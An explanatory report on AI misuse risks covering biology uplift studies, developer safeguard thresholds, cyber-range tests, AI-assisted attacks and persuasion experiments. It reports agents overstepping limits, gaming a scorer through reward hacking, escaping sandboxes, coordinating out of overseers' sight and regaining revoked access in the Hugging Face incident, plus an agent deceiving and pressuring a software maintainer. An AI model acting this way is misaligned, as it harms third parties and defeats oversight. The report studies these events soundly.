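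Many of the 56, however, had requested several materials, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people started the lab work with materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 per cent) succeeded. That rate is probably too high for beginners in general, because the 29 may have been the more able participants. Even so, the result shows that some of the failures came from bad advice, which the models often gave at the step where a text generator should be most useful.

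Better models remove the barrier of bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, and that the mid-2025 models handled poorly written questions much worse. They predict that future trials will find more uplift, which is plausible but untested. Better advice would not help everyone equally. In the original trial, people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and model users' trust in the tools fell between the second week and the eighth.

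SecureBio also builds biology tests that AI developers use, so it has a stake in the results. But its central finding comes from notebooks, so another team with access to them could check it.

### Experts and organised groups

Unlike the participants in the trial, experts have manual skill and can often tell when a model is wrong. Anthropic found signs of this before it released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. The model's system card, the developer's report on its testing, describes how reviewers found errors of a factor of ten or more and figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others kept them in their work.

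The company asked specialists in biology and chemistry to rate the model's help on a scale from 0, no better than a textbook or a simple web search, to 4, comparable to a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, defined as advice that saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert gave it a 4.

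In a separate exercise with a harmless aim, teams planned how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, three had biologists from other fields, and every team had the model and someone skilled in using it. The graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best team of non-specialists beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but no team worked without it, so the exercise can't show how much it added. The exercise also ended with a written plan, as the 2024 studies did.

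Whether organised groups gain anything is harder to establish. According to The Irish Times, Cambridge researchers found that the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram had used several chatbots for propaganda, combat operations and designing explosive devices. This shows that an armed group considers the tools worth using, but not that its bombs became deadlier, since the group was making bombs long before it had chatbots.

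A state weapons programme with experienced staff probably needs little help with a known weapon, so the main concern is that a model could help it develop a new one. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain biological and chemical weapons programmes, which access to an unrestricted model might speed up. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases the company disclosed in September in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research. Much of that research is ambiguous, because the knowledge needed to make a weapon can often also be used to make a vaccine.

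Some experts are not convinced that chatbots have changed much. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, describes their net effect on current biosecurity risk as relatively limited, in a Greek report by enikos.gr on a *New York Times* analysis. According to the report, this may change as developers improve models built specifically for biological research. Some of these models learn from genetic sequences instead of prose, and scientists have already used them to design working viruses that do not exist in nature.

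### Where the developers draw the line

AI companies have to decide how to release a model before anyone knows how much it helps people make weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because, according to the model's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out that it would give dangerous extra help. In July 2025, OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent "High" for biology as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

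Anthropic now uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain, and then use, known chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts that even a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

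The company treats all its recent models as having reached CB-1. According to the summaries on its website (Anthropic, 2026), these include Claude Haiku 5.5, its newest small, inexpensive model. Anthropic concedes in the September card that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold. The label is a decision about safeguards, so it does not contradict the laboratory trial, which in any case tested models from a year earlier.

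In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, it judged that Mythos 5.1 also fell short, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch.

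When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, it again judged that its model fell short of CB-2. In the new model's card, which the blogger Zvi quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to match what teams using it produced in a 16-hour exercise. The estimate for an earlier model was 8.4 days. Yet no plan has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Zvi agrees with the verdict but objects that nobody outside the company can tell what result would have changed it. If Anthropic doesn't set a numerical threshold in advance, each model can look like a small step beyond the last, and the company may notice only afterwards that one of them passed the threshold.

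The threshold judgements concern what a model can do without safeguards, and most people cannot use that version. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same model. Fable is open to anyone and has strong biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable's filters stop most biology research tasks and hand them to an older model, which inconveniences many honest biologists. An ordinary user therefore gets less help than the tests suggest, unless he gets around the filters or finds a comparable model without them.

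Outsiders have verified little of this. Anthropic ran most of the September tests itself, with outside experts helping on some. It also found that the version it had trained not to refuse still occasionally refused or underperformed on harmful biology tasks, which could make a model look less capable than it is. The company does not think this affected its conclusions. Help Net Security lists the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, which measures what AI systems can do, as outside testers of Mythos 5.2. Their testing the model before release does not mean they endorse its developer's conclusions, and the METR findings that Zvi quotes concern AI research, not biology.

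MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* examined the public evidence for the September verdict, which was limited to what Anthropic had chosen to release. The British government has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the lab will have £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, so companies whose models it would need to scrutinise could provide up to two-thirds of its funding.

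## What happens when the text is a command that a computer carries out?

Most of the beginners in the laboratory trial failed at a task they had to complete by hand, but no manual work is needed when a computer carries out the text. Even so, people often argue that a language model can't do harm because it only produces text, and text can't act.

The first premise, that the system only writes text, is true even of an agent, because a model's output is always a string of tokens. The second, that text does nothing by itself, is true of text on paper but false when a computer is set up to run the text. The word "shutdown" does nothing in a novel, but it may switch off a hospital's server if someone types it at the server's controls. The commands that delete a file or send a payment are also lines of text, so a model can do either if its output goes to a computer that runs such commands.

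Text can't act on its own, but an agent can still be dangerous because a computer carries out the commands it writes. Even text that no computer carries out can cause harm if readers act on it. The danger from commands belongs to the whole system and not to the model alone, so a model connected only to a chat window can't delete anyone's files.

### How an agent turns text into action

Suppose the secretary of a tennis club asks an agent how many members haven't paid this year's fee. The software around the model puts her question into the text the model reads, along with a note that the software will run any command the model writes in a certain form.

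The model writes "ls", a standard command that lists files. The software runs it in the folder where the secretary keeps the club's records, gets back three file names and adds them to the text. One file is called "members", so the model next predicts a command to display its first few lines. The software runs this too, and the text now includes the column headings, including "paid".

Next, the model writes a command to count the rows that have "no" in that column. The answer is 0, which is odd because the club is chasing unpaid fees. The model writes another command to list every different entry in the column, which shows that the secretary typed "No" with a capital letter. A corrected count gives 17. The model then writes the answer in an ordinary sentence with no command in it, so the software shows the sentence to the secretary and stops.

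The results came back to the agent as text, so when a command failed, it tried again. The secretary did not have to approve any of the steps. If she had also connected her e-mail, the agent could have sent 17 reminders in the same way, including one to a member who had in fact paid.

Developers can limit the damage by running commands in a sandbox. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes sandboxes as isolated virtual computers that restrict what a model's code can do and whether it can affect anything outside. An agent's danger therefore depends on what the model can do with its access and whether those restrictions work.

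### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a largely automated hacking campaign, which it linked to the Chinese government. The hackers had used Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They succeeded in a few cases, according to Monte Caseros Total's *China está vinculada a "ataques" de piratería impulsados por inteligencia artificial*, a Spanish-language account of the announcement. Anthropic detected the operation in September, shut it down and notified the victims. Its researchers considered it the first reported case of AI directing a hacking campaign with so little human involvement.

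Some security researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing no technical traces of the attack, such as the internet addresses the hackers used. Without them, other security teams could not confirm the account or look for the same intruders. Critics also pointed out that hackers have long automated their work with ordinary software. Anthropic has a commercial interest in people believing its models are powerful, although a company gains little from announcing that spies used its product.

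These objections cast more doubt on how much Claude did than on whether the campaign took place. How much Claude helped the hackers is also unknown, since nobody can say how many of the 30 targets they would have breached without a model.

### What agents can do in a test

In a simulated attack, testers can see every command. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, requires an attacker to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them.

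In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, chance could explain the rise. If the two versions were equally able, a gap at least that large would appear more than a third of the time. But the newer version also finished a second range, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, so Anthropic's models were not the only ones able to do it.

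AISI also uses a set of narrower tasks, which it grades by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of task the best models could complete 80 per cent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded this trend. Only six tasks in the set would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so these tasks can no longer measure the limit of the best models' ability.

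These results are limited because the networks had no active defenders and a model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI said in April that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had beaten it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical successful run by the newest model took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The testers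 gave the models a goal but no method, and the models worked out new techniques by experiment, something AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for the test, and the range had automated protection but no security staff to respond to an intrusion. The network was also small, with no real users. Because of a set-up error, the models started with more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so the result is little evidence of whether they could break in from outside. But AISI thinks the models could do better with a larger budget or a human guide, and it calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

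A second evaluator, Irregular, tests models on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of its hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any at the top level. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that the AISI result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own, given the poor security his agency often finds.

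### The attacks of autumn 2026

Real attackers have had some success against defended systems. On 22 October 2026, the European Commission detected an attack that reportedly disrupted its payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements for more than ten days. Martin (2026) reports in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* that investigators found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data. The attackers reportedly used ARTEX, a publicly available hacking tool that connects to language models. The FBI has traced campaigns using ARTEX back to at least August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline*.

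In November, Canada's foreign ministry discovered a breach of the system that issues export permits. Officials attributed it to attackers using AI tools. The British prime minister also blamed AI tools for an attack that forced some of the welfare department's services offline, as WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) reports.

The Canadian government said that many of the techniques were well known, and that AI helped attackers find and use weaknesses faster. This kind of help mostly lets attackers work faster and make more attempts, and it gives defenders less time to repair a weakness. Nobody has shown how many of these attacks would have failed without a model. ARTEX is popular with groups that were already capable. Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) mentions hackers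 linked to China and North Korea among its users. The known harm so far is mainly disruption, which is much less severe than the mass deaths that people fear from biological weapons.

Safeguards on the leading companies' models may not prevent such attacks for long. Haigh cited AISI's finding that models anyone can download trail the best ones by four to six months, and he expects downloadable models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027.

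### Agents that nobody told to attack

Someone who meant to do harm was behind each of those attacks. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, although nobody had asked them to.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It had turned down their safeguards to measure their full ability, but each agent was supposed to work alone, without access to the internet. Some of the 898 tasks may have been impossible, and 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Agents that got stuck on these tasks found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, where they looked for help.

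METR and Redwood Research, an organisation that studies the risks of AI, examined about 1,300 transcripts. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. In their written reasoning, the goal they gave most often was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Most had already obtained the answers by cheating but expected the scorer to reject those answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they feared, so the attack did not improve their scores.

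The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained login details and a limited amount of private data. Some copied private test material into a public dataset. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. The company isolated the model mainly responsible, delayed its largest training run and paused some other training.

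Some agents wrote that the attack was unethical and left. Another wrote that it should not harm a real company's systems, but continued after a different agent posted the word "GO", which it treated as permission. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped investigate for Hugging Face, said that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved fairly cautiously, but it was still an intruder in the company's systems.

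Later that month, an agent in one of AISI's tests used text to pressure a person. AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, deliberately leaving the internet open and switching off the developers' filters. Its *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

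In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real, publicly used software project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, invented several online identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but he refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. AISI found no resulting harm, but warned that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm. Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, so they aren't independent of one another. AISI also can't say whether the agent, in its text, treated the maintainer as a real person or as part of a fictional exercise.

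### Careless security or faulty training?

Many security specialists blame the companies for poor precautions. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the people who dealt with a related failure in early July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed warnings. OpenAI had software that monitors its models' written reasoning but was not running it on these tests. The company now thinks the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

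AISI had no live monitoring of its exercise either. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the common failure in the summer's incidents was a lack of monitoring. In the same article, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected to describing the agents as "going rogue", because people had built them to hack and then put them where they could do so.

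This account explains how the agents' behaviour reached other people's computers, but not why the agents went beyond their tasks. The security lapses also differed. OpenAI meant to keep its agents offline, while AISI left internet access open on purpose, yet agents in both tests took drastic steps that nobody had requested. In some of AISI's runs, the agent did so even though it had what it needed to solve the task as intended.

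The rival account attributes the behaviour to how the models learned. If a model can fool the automatic check used in reinforcement learning, the training rewards it for cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI examined a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack. It found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment became more frequent during the run, and that the training reinforced these attempts. Messages between agents that were meant to work separately also became more common. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that similar behaviour has appeared at several companies, even though they have a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to prevent it.

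Faulty training explains the persistence and the cheating, but not why the same models behave so differently in different settings. OpenAI built a new test after the incident and found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it was given ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. AISI found a similar effect with GPT-6 Astra in simulations. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the model attacked software projects outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions did not mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 (0.4 per cent) when they forbade it.

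According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the same model had scored 0.0 per cent on OpenAI's test of whether models go beyond their assigned task, while GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards scored 48.2 per cent. The two tests differ, so the results do not contradict each other. But a developer can't assume from a perfect score on its own test that the behaviour has gone.

OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (the model did not reliably do what its developers intended) as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. That seems right for July, because better monitoring would probably have stopped the agents, and better-trained agents would have done little that needed stopping. AI as Normal Technology, a publication by two computer scientists, treats the incidents mainly as a security matter but concedes that controlling more capable agents remains an unsolved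 problem.

Under either account, the developer is responsible, because it trains the model and decides what to connect it to. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist, told The Indian Express that companies avoid responsibility by changing how they describe the technology. In her view, they call a system autonomous when the harm is spectacular, and a mere tool when they can blame a user.

The disagreement matters more for future models than for the July incident. If poor security was the main cause, familiar precautions should prevent most repeats. But each precaution has to withstand the model it is meant to contain, and the Zero Energy result suggests that models are getting better at finding routes their testers did not foresee. Training also has limits, because making one company's model safer doesn't stop a criminal from downloading a different one.

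None of this yet shows that people have lost control of AI agents. The agents in both incidents were mostly still trying to pass the tests they had been given, and people were able to stop them. AISI ended its runs within an hour of the alert, but OpenAI began stopping the runs behind the attack only on 19 July, about seven weeks after one of its teams had seen agents reaching the internet. The agents came closest to resisting in early July, after OpenAI rebuilt the system they had been using to exchange messages, revoked their login details and tightened access. Within days, they had set up a new message board and got back onto the internet. OpenAI had erased the old board only as a side effect of the repairs, but the agents also got around access limits that it had imposed deliberately.

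## Can a language model persuade people better than people can?

In October 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. The volunteer who refused to approve an agent's malicious code shows that a model's text can fail to persuade someone, but one refusal is weak evidence of how people respond on average. To measure that, researchers have paid thousands of people to talk to a model for a few minutes.

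### How a persuasion experiment works

Suppose a team wants to test whether a chatbot can persuade people that their town should ban cars from its centre. Each participant rates their agreement with the ban from 0 to 100, has a typed conversation with a chatbot instructed to argue for it, and then rates their agreement again.

A change in one participant's rating is weak evidence of persuasion, because people's answers drift when they are asked the same question twice. So the team randomly assigns some participants to a control group, who chat about something unrelated. If average agreement rises from 45 to 57 among those who had the persuasive conversation and from 45 to 47 in the control group, the effect of the persuasive conversation is 10 percentage points. To compare a model with human persuaders, the team also randomly assigns participants to talk with a model or a person.

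### Against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared leading models with people who had proven skill at persuasion. They analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of their four experiments, each conversation was about one of ten British policy questions and typically lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was a person or a machine.

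Some of the human persuaders were ordinary people from an online recruitment site. Others were the best 87 of 1,154 people who had competed in a three-week persuasion tournament. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the topics, and the team paid them for about eight hours of research. The 19 professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations each. The top four performers in each of the expert groups won prizes of up to £1,000.

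| Persuader | Shift compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

43 of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. The last row of the table compares them with the AI in their own experiment. By that comparison they had trailed by 6.0 points before the coaching, so the gap shrank by about a third. No individual persuader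 in the first two experiments, coached or not, had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

The AI normally replied with 294 words in less than a second, whereas the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The difference was 0.0 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can write in the time available. Length and speed changed together, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

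That result somewhat weakens the claim of superhuman skill, but a model that ties with coached world-class debaters when slowed down still argues well. The setting also favored the model. Writing 54 words in 95 seconds is about 34 words a minute, and people speak several times faster. The software stopped the human persuaders from pasting in prepared text, which a real campaigner can do.

The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group's average, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' increase. That ratio is imprecise, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere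 from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If it were 11.6 pence, the AI's effect would have been a little less than twice as large.

Altman's forecast has come true for short typed conversations between strangers if "superhuman" means better than the most skilled people a research team could recruit, but not if it means impossible to resist. Among participants who began by opposing the AI's position, 48 per cent supported it afterwards, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the groups of human persuaders.

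### What makes a model persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI persuasion depends on very large models, or on models that know a lot about the person they are talking to, as many people expected. The study covered 19 models and 707 political issues. Its 76,977 participants, all British adults, took part in three experiments of 29,560, 27,605 and 19,812 people.

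Size had a modest effect. The team estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Post-training could matter more. The team took two versions of GPT-4o to be the same size, but OpenAI had post-trained them differently, and their effects were 3.5 points apart.

The researchers also post-trained models to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the most promising one. This added 2.3 points to the effect of the freely downloadable models, which had averaged 7.3. It raised a small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with a version of GPT-4o. So a group with little money could build a strong persuader, and a large company's safeguards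 would not stop it.

In the published version of their study, Hackenburg and colleagues report that tailoring the argument to the person added only 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5. That is evidence against the common fear of "microtargeting", or fitting political messages to individual voters. But the models had at most the participant's own explanation of his view and nine facts such as age, gender and party. The experiment did not test a chatbot with far more information, such as one that has discussed someone's work and marriage with him for two years.

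Of the eight strategies the team tried, offering facts and evidence worked best. Models told to do this shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Storytelling worked less well, and appeals to the participant's moral values did worse than no strategy. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. In the later contest with human experts, models made about 37 such claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down.

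This explanation rests mostly on correlations, because nobody randomized the number of claims directly. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, give a reason for caution. They tested the same instruction to rely on facts and measured the share of participants who ended up on the model's side. The instruction cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points but made little difference with models from the other three companies. Claude was the most persuasive in their tests and Grok generally the least, so results for one model do not necessarily hold for another.

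Some earlier evidence suggests that AI has no advantage. Huang and Wang's 2023 meta-analysis, which *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises, pooled 121 experiments with 53,977 people. It found no difference between AI and human communicators in influencing perceptions, attitudes and behaviour, and found AI less effective at changing intentions. But it covered systems as different as newscasts and live chats, and it predates today's models. Chen and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison over time. Some of the same researchers had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion in a study with an older model, but the newer models beat campaign advertisements in a similar setting.

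Single messages also seem to be capable of less persuasion than conversations. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) showed that one written message can change attitudes even on polarised subjects such as a ban on assault weapons. In the British experiments, however, a 200-word message from GPT-4o shifted opinion by 6.1 points, and one from the much larger GPT-4.5 by only 6.9. Conversations with the same models were 41 and 52 per cent more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interaction or tailored messages over a generic text. Both this study and the British one found that tailoring adds little. The British result on interaction deserves more weight because it appeared in two large experiments with different models.

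### More claims, fewer of them true

A model that persuades by presenting many facts might at least leave people better informed, if those facts are accurate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used a language model with web access to check 466,769 claims from their experiments, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The checking model rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate.

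Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the researchers told the most persuasive version of GPT-4o to focus on facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under the other instructions. That version was also less accurate overall than the less persuasive one. The team estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points. About 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate, they estimated, compared with 16 per cent on average.

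This does not mean that falsehoods persuade better than facts. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model making many claims may run out of reliable ones and start adding weaker ones. In one test, the researchers told a model to invent evidence, and it became no more persuasive. The test is weak, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

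Inaccuracy doesn't seem to put a model at much of a disadvantage either. In the contest with human experts, participants who had heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had lied or made things up. The correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Participants also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. The trade-off isn't inevitable, however. Some models in that contest were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

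### What a shift of ten points means

An average shift of 10 points on a 100-point scale does not mean that 10 per cent of people changed sides. If the average agreement of ten people rises from 40 to 50, each of them may have moved up by 10 points, with most staying on the side they started on. The average would also rise by 10 points if eight people did not move and two went from 20 to 70, clearly reversing their opinion.

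Chen and colleagues' measure is easier to interpret because it counts people. After a conversation with a model, about 20 more participants in every 100 supported cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants than in the comparison group. After a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds, the difference was about 13 or 14 in every 100. The models persuaded more people, but the comparison is between a short video and a conversation in which the chatbot typically wrote more than 600 words.

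People also change their minds more easily about policies like these than about a party or a candidate. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could change people's views of candidates in the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. They randomly assigned people to talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. These conversations changed candidate preferences more than video advertisements typically do. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that the model appeared to sway opponents of its candidate more than supporters, and that facts about policy worked better than discussion of personality.

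Participants in Lin's experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). This might have made them more guarded or more willing to go along. Other evidence suggests that suspicion can help people resist. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) reports that ChatGPT is less persuasive when people think it is politically biased.

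Most of the shift does not last. In the British experiments of 2025, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Among the voters Lin and colleagues studied, about a third remained after more than a month, according to a published summary of their paper. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again after five to ten months. The AI's effect in this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The donation experiment had no detectable effect about four and a half months later, when people decided how much of a new £1 bonus to give.

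The remaining effect of 1.9 points is still notable for one 14-minute chat, because few conversations with a stranger affect anyone's politics ten months later. It also suggests that participants were not simply telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. But its practical importance depends on how many people have such conversations. If a campaign persuaded 2 per cent of voters to talk to its chatbot and 5 per cent of those switched candidates, one voter in 1,000 would have switched. That would change the gap between the candidates by 0.2 percentage points, enough to decide only a very close election. AISI considers it unclear how many people would hold long political conversations with a chatbot outside a survey. However, one person may talk to a chatbot many times, and no one has yet measured whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

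### Arguing for conspiracy theories

The experiments on policy mostly concern questions on which reasonable people differ. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can talk people into believing something false. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. The team fact-checked the theories and judged about nine in ten to be false.

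The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the team had removed. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it. The difference in size between these effects could be due to chance. Participants trusted AI more after either kind of conversation, and slightly more after the misleading kind. The ordinary version of GPT-4o gave similar results and argued for the theories just as readily, so OpenAI's safeguards for that model offered little protection here.

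Truth had some advantages that don't show up in the averages. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of the people who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. In a later experiment, participants wrote a social media post before and after talking to the model. Hearing the case against a theory made them much less willing to post in its favour, while hearing the case for it changed their posts little. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they start to suspect in private.

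The researchers then had the model hold a second conversation with the people it had misled, in which it admitted the deception and rebutted its false claims. This left average belief in the falsehoods below its starting level, by 5.8 points in the first experiment. One participant's estimate of the chance that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 per cent to 99 per cent after the first conversation, then fell to 10 per cent after the correction. This is encouraging, but the correction came immediately and from the same source as the lie, and a propagandist would not provide one.

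Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut its power to promote the theories by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, but barely affected its power to debunk them. The model didn't promote the theory in about 15 per cent of the conversations in which it was supposed to, often because the accurate facts it listed amounted to a case against the theory. When it did promote the theory, it still had nearly two-thirds of the effect it had without the instruction.

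A language model could mislead people using only true statements. Suppose a company's director sold shares the day before a factory explosion. The sale suggests that he knew what was coming, unless the reader also learns that he sold shares every month. A fact-checker would find no error in the statement about the sale.

The team later tested four newer models with their normal safeguards and permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points. A developer can therefore build a capable model that resists this kind of misuse, though three of the four companies had not done so. When promoting a theory, Claude made false claims about half as often as Gemini and Grok but was at least as persuasive. This fits the finding that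 the persuasive effect does not come from lies.

### Is it harmful to be moved by evidence?

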